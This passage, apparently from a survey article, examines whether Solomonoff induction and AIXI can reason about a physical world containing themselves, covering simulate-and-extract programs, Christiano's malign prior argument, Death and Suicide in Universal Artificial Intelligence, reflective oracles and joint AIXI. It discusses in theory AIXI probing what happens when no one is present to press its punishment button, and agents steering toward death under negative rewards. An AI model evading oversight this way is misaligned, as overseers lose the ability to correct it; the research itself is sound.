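This argument does not depend on the percept stream. Bennett accepts that for a passive predictor of deterministic binary sequences, changing the universal machine changes the number of errors by only a constant, and he attributes the problem to interaction. His objection therefore largely does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor, although it is as phenomenalist as AIXI. The objection would apply to a physicalist agent that ranked whole worlds by program length, because that agent would also have to choose a universal machine.

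## The reply that the programs encode physics, 2010 to 2025

Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer Bensinger's charge by arguing that the best programs probably already contain a physical world and a bridge from that world to the percepts. For example, a camera that has run for years in a busy kitchen might have recorded steam, shadows, open newspapers and an eclipse through the window. One short set of laws covers all of this, so the shortest program that prints the footage probably uses those laws to simulate a universe with the kitchen in it, then reads off what reaches the camera.

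Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in 2011 that a thinker using Solomonoff induction eventually learns that the simplest explanation of its experiences is a lawful external universe, plus a description of how its sense organs fit into that universe. One commenter on Christiano's essay *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011) made the bolder claim that AIXI would "solve physics, in the grand sense" by simulating universes from the big bang onwards until it found those that matched its observations.

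### What the kitchen costs

Suppose the camera sends a million bits a second. A program that simulates the kitchen needs a fixed number of bits, however long the footage runs. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's breakdown of this number into the laws of physics, the starting conditions, and a pointer to the right place. Hutter put the laws at up to 160,000 bits and the pointer to one person at 111, and the starting conditions may be simple. Nobody has measured how many bits the program needs to recognise a camera among particles and turn the light on its sensor into the right string of bits, but ten million is a deliberately high guess. The total is then about 10.2 million bits, or ten seconds of footage. A program that stored the footage would contain 3.6 billion bits after one hour.

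Storage is a feeble rival, though, since any video compressor beats it too. The serious competitor predicts pixels from earlier pixels, with rules for how edges move and how shadows lengthen during the afternoon. Neither it nor the simulation can predict everything. The grain on the sensor, for example, is noise to any program. A program for M handles noise by copying bits from its own random input, and each copied bit adds one to its length. These are invented figures for the three programs:

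| Program | Fixed cost in bits | Cost per second of footage |
|---|---|---|
| Store the footage | almost none | 1,000,000 |
| Predict pixels from pixels | 1,000,000 | 200,100 |
| Simulate physics and read off the camera | 10,200,000 | 200,000 |

The last two programs both use 200,000 bits a second to encode noise, so the noise doesn't affect the comparison. The pixel rules need 9.2 million fewer bits than the simulation at the start, but 100 more each second. The totals are equal after 92,000 seconds, a little over a day. After a year, the simulation's total is about three billion bits smaller.

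This result depends on those 100 bits. If the pixel rules lost only one bit a second, the simulation would need 106 days to catch up, and if they lost nothing it never would. The reply therefore assumes that pixel rules keep losing bits because a rich stream keeps producing events they don't cover. The eclipse needs one patch and a dropped glass needs another, and each patch makes the program longer, while the laws of physics covered these cases from the start.

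A simulated universe contains a huge number of chance events that never affect the camera, such as the decay of an atom in a distant star. These events don't reduce the total weight in M of the programs that simulate that universe. If a program reads k coin flips to settle them, each version has 2^−k times the weight of a program without the extra flips, but all 2^k versions print the same percepts, so together they have the same weight as that program.

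### How good the bet is

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the reading-off code a "claw", and separates two assumptions that people tend to run together. The first is that the shortest programs build a world on the work tape and then extract somebody's observations from it. The second is that the program's text divides in the same way, with the world in one stretch and the claw in another. Carlsmith thinks the first is the better bet, since a program that somehow interleaved the two descriptions might be shorter. (Hutter's division into q and s was unstable for much the same reason.)

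Even the first assumption has less support than one might expect. The usual argument compares a simulation with a program that lists the observations bit by bit. Carlsmith worries that this mistakes the options that come to mind for all the computable ones, when there may be many ways to compress a stream that nobody has thought of. Another argument is that we live in an external world and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth, so it must arrive at programs that contain such a world. Carlsmith finds this a bit question-begging. The convergence theorem also doesn't establish that conclusion, because it shows only that the induction reaches the right probabilities for percepts, not that it identifies what produces them.

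The bet also assumes that a program's running time doesn't count against it. In the discussion under Wyeth's essay, one commenter recommends a version of Solomonoff induction that limits the length and running time of programs, so that a computer could run it in principle. This version keeps an error bound relative to any predictor that fits within the limits. Another commenter answers that the time limit will usually exclude our own universe, because simulating it takes an absurd amount of computation, so the surviving programs won't correspond to scientific hypotheses. The first commenter points out that most science outside particle physics is about finding effective approximations anyway. The second replies that when we compare theories, we count the complexity of the theory but not of the approximations we use to work out its consequences.

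Both have a point. A predictor with a time limit might well have programs about rooms, sofas and cats, which would answer the charge that its hypotheses contain no world. But these programs would not be about atoms, so the argument that one short set of laws covers everything would no longer explain why the predictor favored them.

### What a physicalist predictor could gain

Defenders have a second argument that doesn't depend on guessing what short programs look like. The loss bound applies to any physicalist predictor whose forecasts a program can compute, as it did to Bensinger's proposal. If the predictor takes 10.2 million bits to describe, it can beat M by at most 10.2 million bits of log loss over the camera's entire future. Averaged over the first year, that is at most about a three-millionth of a bit per bit of footage.

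The number of wrong predictions is limited in a similar way. For a computable binary sequence with no randomness, it is at most proportional to the sequence's complexity, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For random sources, Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's earlier result that if a predictor that knows the true distribution makes E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a term of order √E. So a physicalist that knew the correct laws from the start and still made a million errors would be ahead by at most some multiple of a thousand errors, where the multiple depends on how complex the laws are.

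This shows that a physicalist would not predict percepts much better than M in the long run, at least if the physicalist's forecasts are computable. It doesn't support the claim that M's programs contain physics, because M predicts nearly as well as the physicalist whether or not anything in it resembles a world.

### The locked cupboard and the second cable

Suppose the bet succeeds, and nearly all the weight goes to programs that simulate a kitchen. A program still gains or loses weight only through the bits it prints. If one program has a jar of jam in a cupboard that stays locked, another has nothing in that cupboard, and the jam never affects the footage, then the odds between the two programs never change. Their lengths alone set those odds, as with the pendulum and the alternator.

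Weighting programs by length often gives sensible results in such cases. A program that applies our physics everywhere is shorter than one that applies it near the camera and deletes the galaxies too far away to see, because the deletion takes an extra instruction. Programs with unseen galaxies therefore get most of the weight. A physicalist reasoner has no better evidence about the jam in the cupboard, since no one has a percept that bears on it. But unlike M, a physicalist reasoner has a probability for the jam, which one can look up and dispute.

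The reading-off code has a different limitation. Suppose one cable runs from the camera to the predicting computer, and another runs from the camera to a recorder next door. One program reads the bits off the first cable, and a second program reads them off the other. The two programs print the same output until somebody unplugs one of the cables, and neither specifies that its cable leads to a predictor.

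So the code locates a stream of data, possibly in the wrong building. That doesn't identify which physical process is using the data to update weights over programs, and a program gains nothing by specifying the process unless it makes a difference to the percepts. Bensinger wanted bridges that reached that process. In a simulate-and-extract program, the bridge reaches only as far as the wire, and the fixed link covers the rest.

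### Existential despair

The reply is awkward for AIXI, whose programs take the agent's actions as input. A full simulation of the physical world includes the computer that the agent runs on, so it already produces those actions and does not need them as a separate input.

Christiano worked this out in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. An agent A, which is some computable approximation to AIXI, runs on a computer inside an indestructible box. Wire W1 carries signals into the box and wire W2 carries signals out. The universe has simple laws that A can infer. Christiano compares two models:

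- **Model 1:** A's outputs set the signal on W2. Everything else follows physical law, and A receives the signal on W1.
- **Model 2:** A's outputs have no effect. Everything follows physical law, including A's computer, and A receives the signal on W1.

Both models predict perfectly, because the computer, following physical law, puts A's outputs on W2. But Model 1 has to specify where in the universe the outputs enter and how they set the voltage there. Christiano estimates that this takes 10,000 bits and considers the figure optimistic. Model 2 doesn't need those bits, so it has 2^10,000 times the weight.

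The models differ only in what they predict would have happened if A had acted differently, and AIXI's equation depends on those predictions. Under Model 2, every action leads to the same percepts, so the model adds the same amount to the value of each action and doesn't affect which one A chooses. You might then expect A to act sensibly, as if it believed Model 1, though for a strange reason.

Christiano thinks this is unlikely, because many models shorter than Model 1 also give A's outputs some effect. Model 3, an intentionally silly example, is the same as Model 2 except that a large reward follows if A ever outputs 0011011000111010100. That exception takes far fewer than 10,000 bits to state. A would try the string, get no large reward, and move on to Model 4, which has a different string. The real competitors would be less silly, but Christiano expects models of this general kind to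 determine what A does and make its behaviour very arbitrary.

Christiano does see a way for a real machine to avoid this problem. A can't simulate a universe that contains A, so it can check only a few of the bits that Model 2 implies for W2, whereas it can easily check Model 1. If A counts every unchecked bit against Model 2, it may favour Model 1. But A would then behave well only because it fails to realise something, and that is a fragile safeguard. A might come to realise it by observing its own circuits at work, or by using inference methods that rely on the fact that an algorithm produces its outputs.

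Wyeth replied in 2025 with two objections. The first is that AIXI doesn't work this way, because its actions are free inputs that no program has to explain. As long as AIXI sees its actuators perform the actions it chose, its record of those choices explains the actions perfectly, and more simply than physics could.

This is right about the definition, but it doesn't obviously touch the 10,000 bits. Model 1 gets the actions for free as well. It pays for the instruction that puts them on W2 instead of somewhere else in the universe. Wyeth's point has more force if A models only its surroundings and doesn't start from the beginning of the universe. Model 2 must then describe A's computer and all the software on it, which Model 1 can leave out. Christiano says that the same problem arises in these more realistic settings, but the comparison between the models is much closer there. (The exact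 AIXI is safe for a different reason: its actions are incomputable, so Model 2 isn't in its hypothesis class.)

The second objection is that possibilities in which actions make no difference should cancel out when AIXI compares its options. Christiano accepts this for Model 2, so the disagreement is about Model 3 and similar models. A commenter on the original essay argued that a model in which the same string leads to punishment should be just as long, so the two would offset each other. Christiano had compared the situation to Pascal's wager, and thought it outlandishly unlikely that all the strange models would cancel and leave normal behaviour. Neither side offers a proof, and the answer may well depend on the choice of universal machine, which determines which strange models are short.

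### Worlds with inhabitants

Christiano's better-known argument, from 2016, also takes the simulations seriously. If short programs simulate universes, some of those universes will have inhabitants. Mark Xu's restatement, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, notes that a lawful universe can take very few bits to specify, as in Conway's Game of Life, where a simple rule for switching the cells of a grid on and off produces rich patterns. Inhabitants who worked out that someone elsewhere was using M to make important decisions could arrange for the bits that a simple claw would extract to match that person's percepts. Their program would gain weight as the matches accumulated, and they could then change the output at a chosen moment to influence a decision. The program with the most weight would then contain a world and a bridge, as the reply says, but the world would be the inhabitants' own.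 Critics answer that nothing on the work tape shows the inhabitants what the machine is printing, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* says that the argument never made sense. Wyeth at first rejected it too, but now thinks it isn't obviously flawed, though it depends on many conditions. For instance, the other universe must be simple, must evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, and must have a lot of computing power to spare.

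### Weighing observers by their addresses

The reply leaves the world buried inside the programs. One way to bring it out is to put worlds and addresses into the theory of probability itself. UDASSA, an idea that Dai proposed on a mailing list in the late 1990s, combines the universal distribution (UD) with an "absolute self-selection assumption" (ASSA). Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* credits Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark as well. The theory gives a weight to each observer-moment, a brief stretch of one observer's experience, according to the programs that print a description of it. Its supporters usually assume that the shortest such program consists of a universe U and a locator x, so the weight is roughly

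2^−(length(U) + length(x))

and you should expect to be an observer whose universe and address are both simple. In effect, this turns Hutter's rule for choosing a theory into a rule for guessing who you are.

UDASSA handles infinite universes well. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many exact copies of you, and their probabilities can't all be equal and add up to one. With locators, all but a few of the copies have very long addresses, and the total weight is finite. If there are two copies and their addresses are equally long, they have equal weight, as most people would expect.

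Carlsmith examined the theory at length and found its implications rather hard to accept. In one example, a million identical people are in identical rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and a locator gives the room number in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four (1010). Carlsmith's machine uses a three-symbol alphabet, so each extra digit divides the weight by three. Under the theory, you are therefore 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

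It is hard to believe that a room number has this kind of power, and Carlsmith uses a bet to bring out why. With only two rooms, numbered 1 and 2, the odds are three to one in favour of room 1. Someone offers you $30 if you are in room 1, in return for $70 if you are in room 2. The expected gain is

0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5

so you accept. But the occupant of the other room has the same evidence and accepts too, and between them the two lose $40 every time.

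Carlsmith admits that binary room numbers are a caricature of the real locator. Nobody knows what the real locator would be, which is a worse problem. It might select points in space, computers, or causal structures, and each choice gives different probabilities. Carlsmith concludes that we are close to clueless about what the theory implies, even in toy cases.

UDASSA is also an odd way to make Solomonoff induction physicalist. Christiano, defending it in 2011, explained that people who reason in Solomonoff's way normally conclude that the lawful universe in their best explanation is real. The absolute self-selection assumption omits this step and treats a probability distribution over experiences as basic. Christiano has also said that he applies the complexity prior only to a "subjective state", not to worlds with a marked position in them. On this version, UDASSA is as phenomenalist as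 M, although it is the theory that specifies world and address most explicitly. Carlsmith would rather keep an ordinary physical world and treat (U, x) as a hypothesis about which person in it you are. That reading is physicalist but uses the same formula, so the formula is compatible with both readings.

Dai, who later gave up UDASSA, pointed out that it also loses M's ability to predict the next percept from the earlier ones, because it weighs observer-moments separately and doesn't link them into lives. Suppose a machine copies you and later copies the copy. UDASSA assigns weights to the three resulting people, but it doesn't determine whether you should have expected to end up as the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3.

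### The price of a bridge

Kosoy objects to counting the bridge towards the length of a physical hypothesis at all. In the kitchen example, the laws took 160,000 bits and the code for reading the webcam footage off the universe took ten million, about 98 per cent of the total. It seems perverse for a theory of particles to start with a tiny weight because a webcam takes so many bits to describe.

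M also gives a program no extra weight for putting its observer in a sensible place. In an example that Wyeth attributes to Kosoy, the percepts might come from the inside of a star or from a random cloud of dust under M, so a program needs extra bits to specify that they come from sensors on a robot or a brain. Wyeth's explanation is that Solomonoff induction has no bias towards being "running on a computer", although anything that makes inferences about our universe is presumably part of it. This changed Wyeth's mind about Christiano's 2016 argument. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would restrict themselves to inhabited planets anyway, so their program needs almost no extra bits for that part of the address.

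Ten million bits is very little compared with years of footage, and the loss bound guarantees that M recovers, but only as the data separate the programs. A program with worse physics and a much shorter bridge keeps the greater weight until its extra prediction loss exceeds its advantage in length. If the difference in physics lies in something that hasn't happened yet, such as the outcome of a new experiment, the past footage can't separate the programs.

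*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes the need for a theory of particles to include its own instructions for finding a webcam. The agent finds its percepts by working out on which inputs the universe runs the agent's program, and it uses the same bridge transform to do this for every hypothesis.

An agent can meaningfully ask whether the universe runs a program only if it is uncertain what the program outputs. If it is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, for example, it has no other result whose physical effects it could compare with what it sees, so the universe trivially counts as running that computation. With ordinary probability distributions the problem becomes general, and the transform implies that more or less every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use hypotheses that leave some probabilities open, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The agent needs this kind of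 uncertainty about programs' outputs, and also about its own future actions if it is to ask what would follow from them.

The theory's monotonicity principle rules out preferring that a computation not run, other things being equal, but most people would prefer that nobody ran a simulation of a person in agony. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after it appeared, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy had found no solution without some strange philosophical consequence, but still considered the theory the best guess about how a reasoner could treat itself as part of the physical world.

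### Getting a belief about the cat out of M

Suppose you want to know how probable it is that the cat is behind the sofa. A physicalist reasoner with hypotheses about the living room has a number for this already. To get one from Solomonoff induction, you would need a test C that inspects a program's work tape and decides whether it represents a cat behind a sofa. You could then add up the weights:

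P(C | x) = (weight of the programs that print x and pass the test) / (weight of all the programs that print x)

If simulating the room is the shortest way to predict the footage, as the reply assumes, most of the weight belongs to programs that do so, and the estimate of the cat's position will probably be reasonable. When the cat's position affects later footage, that footage will also correct the estimate. Critics who grant this concede a lot, because a predictor of percepts can then have hypotheses with as much physical content as anyone could want, provided that its input stream is rich and its computing time is unlimited.

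But the definition of M doesn't include the test, so somebody would have to write it. The test would have to recognise a cat in the data structures of any program, including programs that represent space in ways no human has thought of. (Mennen's agent, which counts the paperclips on the work tape, needs a similar test.) And the answer about the jam in the locked cupboard would depend on the universal machine, even if M stayed the same. The reply therefore establishes that the hypotheses have physical content, but M's beliefs are still about the percept stream.

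## Whether a predictor of percepts can represent itself, 2012 to 2025

If the best programs for a percept stream simulate a physical world, the simulation ought to include the computer that runs the reasoner. A reasoner that could use this fact would expect its percepts to change or stop if something crushed the computer. It would also treat its actions as events with causes, since the computer produces them. Bensinger doubted that AIXI could do either.

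### The price of an ending

Bensinger imagines someone building AIXI on impossibly powerful hardware and rewarding it for scientific exploration. In one experiment, AIXI crushes itself with an anvil. According to Bensinger, the standard hypothesis class contains no sequences that end, so AIXI can only compare different percepts it might receive after the anvil smashes its hardware.

Bensinger argues that admitting programs that halt would not solve the problem, because the shortest program that matches the past will never be one that halts just after the anvil fills the camera's view. AIXI's percepts have never stopped before, so every program that matches them has kept printing. An instruction to halt at the anvil takes extra bits, and the shorter programs without it fit the past percepts equally well. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the halting version of a program has about a millionth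 of the weight of the original. An instruction to print a special DEATH symbol forever would also take extra bits. Bensinger compares this to repeatedly burning and cutting yourself in unlikely ways while making toast. You might expect another accident the next time you tried, but you wouldn't expect the universe to cease to exist.

The usual definition of AIXI does allow for endings, however. It uses monotone machines, and some of their programs stop printing, which is where the missing probability of a semimeasure comes from. They don't need a halt instruction to do this, so an ending doesn't always require extra bits. For example, a program could search for prime numbers that are one less than a square and print a bit for each one it finds. It would print a bit for 3 and then search forever without printing another, because k² − 1 = (k − 1)(k + 1), which is never prime when k is above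 2. It would take extra instructions to keep the program printing.

This is a contrived program, but one that simulates physics can fall silent just as cheaply. The laws of motion crush the simulated camera without any special instruction about anvils. What the program prints next depends on its reading-off code:

| How the code gets each percept | What it prints after the anvil |
|---|---|
| Reads the voltage at a certain place in the robot | Whatever it finds in the wreckage, perhaps zeros for ever |
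| Waits for the camera to finish its next frame | Nothing |
| Looks for the nearest working camera of this model | Another camera's frames |

All three versions print the same percepts until the anvil lands, so until then their relative probabilities depend only on their lengths. If the voltage code takes 1,000 bits and the waiting code takes 990, silence starts out 1,024 times as probable as wreckage. A different universal machine could reverse that order. Bensinger is right that AIXI may have no good reason to expect its percepts to end, but it may also have no good reason to rule that out.

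Experience can sometimes settle which version is correct before the anvil falls. Suppose a power cut turns off the robot, including its computer, for an hour. When the robot comes back on, the wall clock has jumped forward between one frame and the next. The waiting code predicts this jump, whereas the voltage code predicts an hour of zeros, and the third version would have switched to another camera. A reasoner that has been through a few power cuts therefore has evidence for the waiting code, which predicts silence if the camera never works again. One reader of Bensinger's dialogue suggested a similar case, in which AIXI runs on several machines that share data. Each time a machine breaks, AIXI learns that it can no longer see or act there. It could learn to protect the others this way, although it would never observe the loss of the last one.

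### Replies from the specialists

Three anonymous AIXI specialists commented on Bensinger's essays, and one answered the anvil argument at length. This specialist saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving the same observation forever ("black" or "nothing") with a fixed reward. The specialist argued that AIXI considers every computable possibility of this kind, so it can predict everything about its death that affects its rewards. It might still drop the anvil before learning that this is a bad idea, but any learner, including a human, might make the same mistake.

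The specialist treated hardware damage the same way. Suppose that from cycle 718 onwards, a fault makes the robot stretch out its right arm whenever AIXI chooses the left. This is just another environment, and it belongs to the hypothesis class as long as a program can compute the fault's effect. AIXI will believe it chose the left arm and see the right one move.

This is a good answer for faults between AIXI's decisions and the world, but a blow to the chip could also change the decisions themselves. AIXI can represent the results as an environment in which its choices no longer have any effect, but that represents a loss of control over the robot, not a change in what AIXI would choose. The specialist added that AIXI needs no upgrades, because nothing could improve on a chip that computes the incomputable. That is true of the exact AIXI, but a computable approximation could gain a great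 deal from a better chip, and this was the case Bensinger was worried about.

In *The problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes training AIXI with punishments that grow as it gets closer to danger, so that it learns to expect an enormous one if it reaches the danger. Rob replies that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could hope to get, and that fear of it might then dominate AIXI's behavior. AIXI would also notice that people's hands move towards a button before each punishment, and as a good Bayesian it might want to find out what happens at the edge of a cliff when nobody is there to press the button.

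Hutter apparently expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice. According to a commenter who had discussed it with him, he thinks AIXI would see its body through its camera, as you see your own hand when you write, and would form a model of its hardware by compressing what it sees. The commenter thought the model might leave out the part that produces and stores the action bits.

Such a model may well be enough to deal with anvils, since a robot that has seen its crushed arm stop moving has some evidence about what crushing does. Rob objects that AIXI might expect to keep affecting the world some other way, perhaps by lifting heavier objects telepathically once its clumsy body is gone. But a program that predicts this would need extra bits to specify how it works, while a program that sends AIXI's actions through the robot's motors already predicts that broken motors do nothing. A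 more serious problem is that the model leaves out the part of the robot that does the reasoning.

### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AIXI has had an estimate of its chance of death all along, namely the missing probability. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, they define the loss as

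L(ha) = 1 − Σ ν(e | ha)

where the sum runs over every percept e that could come next. An agent dies in a cycle if the environment returns no percept, and L is the probability that this happens. An agent is a rule that turns histories into actions, so without a new percept it can't act again.

They also consider a second definition, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and where it always receives the same "death percept". The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises reward. Adding a death percept to the environment, with exactly the missing probability and a reward of 0, turns the first definition into the second without changing the value of any policy. This partly supports the specialist who saw no difference between an ending and an endless blank, but the two are interchangeable only if the reward during the blank is zero.

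That hidden zero can reverse an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent knows its environment and has ten cycles left. It can stay where it is for a reward of 0.3 per cycle, or 3 in total, or step off a cliff and get 0, so it stays. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes no difference to an agent's choices when no probability is missing. Here, however, staying is now worth −7 and death is still worth 0, so the agent steps off the cliff. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they always are. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was able to, but they note that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

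AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to infer its chance of dying from a history in which it has always survived. Suppose that the true environment has a 1 per cent chance of killing it in every cycle. AIXI's hypothesis class also contains a safe version of this environment, which gives the percepts the same relative probabilities but never ends. Survival has a probability of 0.99 per cycle in the true environment and 1 in the safe version, so each cycle AIXI survives shifts the odds towards the safe version. After a thousand cycles, they have shifted by a factor of about 23,000. Only AIXI's death could shift them back, and AIXI can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that if a program can compute the true environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying next goes to zero along the history it lives through, however dangerous the environment is.

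This applies only to the actions AIXI takes. If jumping off a cliff is the only danger and AIXI never jumps, the true environment and the safe twin assign the same probabilities to everything it sees, so their relative odds don't change. AIXI may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

Survival would mislead a physicalist reasoner too if it were the only evidence. Anyone who survives a thousand rounds of a supposedly deadly game has reason to doubt that it is deadly. But a physicalist can also watch other players die, notice that they are built much like itself, and conclude that the game could kill it too. Rob says this is why he thinks of himself as one mind among many. For AIXI, another player's death is one more percept, which affects its estimate of its own death only if some program connects the two, as a simulation with the waiting code would.

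Sterkenburg objects to interpreting the missing probability as an ending. He argues that if the framework is universal because any learning problem can be encoded as a string, then the end of the universe can be encoded too, and no gap in the probabilities is needed to represent it. One could answer that Martin and colleagues do almost exactly this when they add the death percept. But a universal mixture over the enlarged set of percepts would still have missing probability, because some programs would print the death percept and others would simply stop producing output. The theory would then represent death in two ways, only one of them intended. Sterkenburg regards the gap as primarily a formal necessity, required for the hypothesis class to contain a universal member. He also finds it unclear what it would mean for a predictor to converge on a source that might stop.

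### Missing probability as ignorance

The interpretation of the gap affects decisions once an agent has goals other than reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let AIXI pursue any continuous utility function over histories, so they had to decide how to value histories that end. They show that the death interpretation is at least consistent. Each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which the probability that a history ends at a given point equals the probability missing there. But they know of no strong argument that this missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

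They find it just as natural to say that a program that stops printing has stopped making predictions, and that the missing probability measures ignorance about what comes next. The agent's beliefs are then a whole set of distributions instead of one. The set contains every distribution p with

p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A

so each member keeps the probabilities that ν does assign and shares out the missing part among the possible continuations in its own way. A cautious agent values a policy by the member of the set that gives it the lowest expected utility. For these semimeasures, this lowest value equals what mathematicians call the Choquet integral.

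Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to a light and 0.3 to darkness, leaving 0.2 unassigned. The light is worth 10 and darkness is worth 4.

| What happens to the missing 0.2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| It is the chance of death, worth 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2 |
| It goes to the worst continuation | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
| Normalisation divides it in proportion | 6.2 / 0.8 = 7.75 |

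If darkness were worth 0, the first two rows would agree. Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI likewise behaves the same whether the gap stands for death or for pessimistic ignorance, whenever its possible rewards include 0 and are never negative, as is usual. The worst that can follow any history is then an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as stopping.

With other rewards, the two can lead to opposite choices. In an example from the paper, action 1 brings a reward of 1 and action 2 brings a reward of 2, but action 2 has a one-in-two chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t is multiplied by 2^−t. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 in total, while always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3 if the gap is death. If the gap is ignorance, a pessimist fills the missing cycles with the lowest possible reward, which here is 1. Always choosing action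 2 then brings at least 1 in every cycle, for a discounted total of 1, plus an extra 1 in each cycle whose reward the program predicts, which adds 1/3. Action 2 is now worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it.

The ignorance interpretation has a technical advantage. If the environment is semicomputable and a program can approximate a non-negative, continuous utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the pessimistic value from below. Under the death interpretation, this generally fails when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter don't think that ignorance in itself justifies pessimism, and they suggest looking for a better-founded way to normalise.

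In an informal essay about this research, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth argues that the death interpretation fails in both directions. Some gaps have nothing to do with death. A program that copies another one but stops after n bits needs enough extra bits to specify n. The number 2³⁰, about a billion, might take 10 bits to specify, while an ordinary number of that size takes about 30. Such programs therefore make silence after exactly 2³⁰ bits about a million times as probable as silence at a typical point nearby, whether or not AIXI is in danger. AIXI could also expect to die without expecting any gap. It might predict blackness, or that it will go on watching the world without being able to affect it. Wyeth often pictures the time after his own death in these two ways, and finds it hard to say that AIXI would be making a factual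 mistake.

Wyeth's essay also argues that AIXI needn't believe that the world is one of its programs, only that one of them computes the world as AIXI sees it. He thinks that going further would overinterpret the mathematics or add a commitment to solipsism that it doesn't contain. On this view, AIXI needn't believe that reality consists of a machine for sending it percepts, because its hypotheses are about appearances, which is close to what the critics said.

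### Agents inside the computation

A physical reasoner should also be able to represent its own behaviour. AIXI can't, because its actions enter each hypothesis as free inputs. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring instead proposed several degrees of embedding an agent in the universe's computation. Wyeth and Hutter's paper on embeddedness failures describes the most extreme version, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment machine's tape.

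Such an agent has no private work tape and no protected channel for its percepts. Percepts and the impact of an anvil are both changes that the environment makes to those bits. Wyeth and Hutter think that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. It doesn't determine what the agent's probabilities range over, or whether the agent has any, because that depends on what the bits compute.

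A less drastic approach lets the hypotheses refer to the agent. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles, and Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used them to define a version of AIXI. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine prints 1 greater than p?", where that machine may consult the same oracle.

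The oracle avoids a paradox of self-reference because it may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold it is asked about. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always giving the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle says yes half the time, the machine prints 1 half the time, so its probability is exactly one half and a random answer is allowed.

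AIXI with a reflective oracle is no harder to compute than the environments in its class, which also have the oracle, so its hypotheses can account for its own actions. The oracle also removes the missing probability, because it must return an answer even when a machine never prints anything. Wyeth's essay connects this with the ignorance interpretation, since choosing a reflective oracle amounts to selecting one distribution from each set.

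Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Leike and colleagues showed that a series of computable guesses can settle on a suitable oracle, so this version of AIXI can be approximated by a procedure that can be stopped at any time for its current answer. The approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat the prospect of improving itself, which was one of Bensinger's original complaints.

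### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to make AIXI explain its own actions is to put them in the string. Write the whole history as a₁e₁a₂e₂… and apply the universal distribution M to all of it. The probability of the next percept is then

M(a₁e₁…a_t e_t) / M(a₁e₁…a_t)

Joint AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward under these probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter note that people usually assumed such an agent would fail, but that nobody appeared to have analysed it in detail.

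A program for joint AIXI gains weight by predicting the actions as well as the percepts. Take the earlier example with two buttons, where Dead starts out twice as probable as Live. Pressing left brings a reward of 2 in both environments, and pressing right brings 5 in Live and nothing in Dead. Now suppose that each program also predicts the agent's first action. Dead gives a probability of 3/4 to left, and Live gives a probability of 3/4 to right. (Perhaps whoever wires up right-hand buttons also builds agents that like them.)

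For AIXI, pressing right has an expected immediate reward of about 1.67, which is less than 2. For joint AIXI, pressing right is evidence about the wiring. The odds of 2 to 1 in favour of Dead become 2 × 1/4 to 1 × 3/4, or 2 to 3, so the probability of Live rises from 1/3 to 3/5. The expected immediate reward rises to 3, so right is the better choice even for an agent that looks only one cycle ahead.

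Joint AIXI's reasoning is a kind of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. AIXI follows causal decision theory, which considers only what the action brings about. A causal theorist would say that pressing a button can't change how someone wired it, and that joint AIXI mistakes a sign of a good outcome for a cause of it. Wyeth and Hutter mention a compromise in which programs still predict actions but gain or lose weight only through the percepts. It dominates AIXI's mixture, so its total log loss on the percepts exceeds that mixture's by at most a fixed number of bits. They also point out that joint AIXI is a rather short-sighted evidential reasoner, because it plans ahead without treating its intended later actions as evidence.

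### Failing to learn an echo

Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that joint AIXI will learn. The theorem requires some distribution in the class to generate the whole string, but joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in the class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

In their test environment, each action is a 0 or a 1, and the next percept is the same bit. A person would spot this pattern almost at once, but joint AIXI may never learn it. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown in 2011 that M can fail to predict the even-numbered bits of a sequence even when each one repeats the bit before it. This can happen only if no program can compute the other bits. So for some series of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept doesn't converge to 1.

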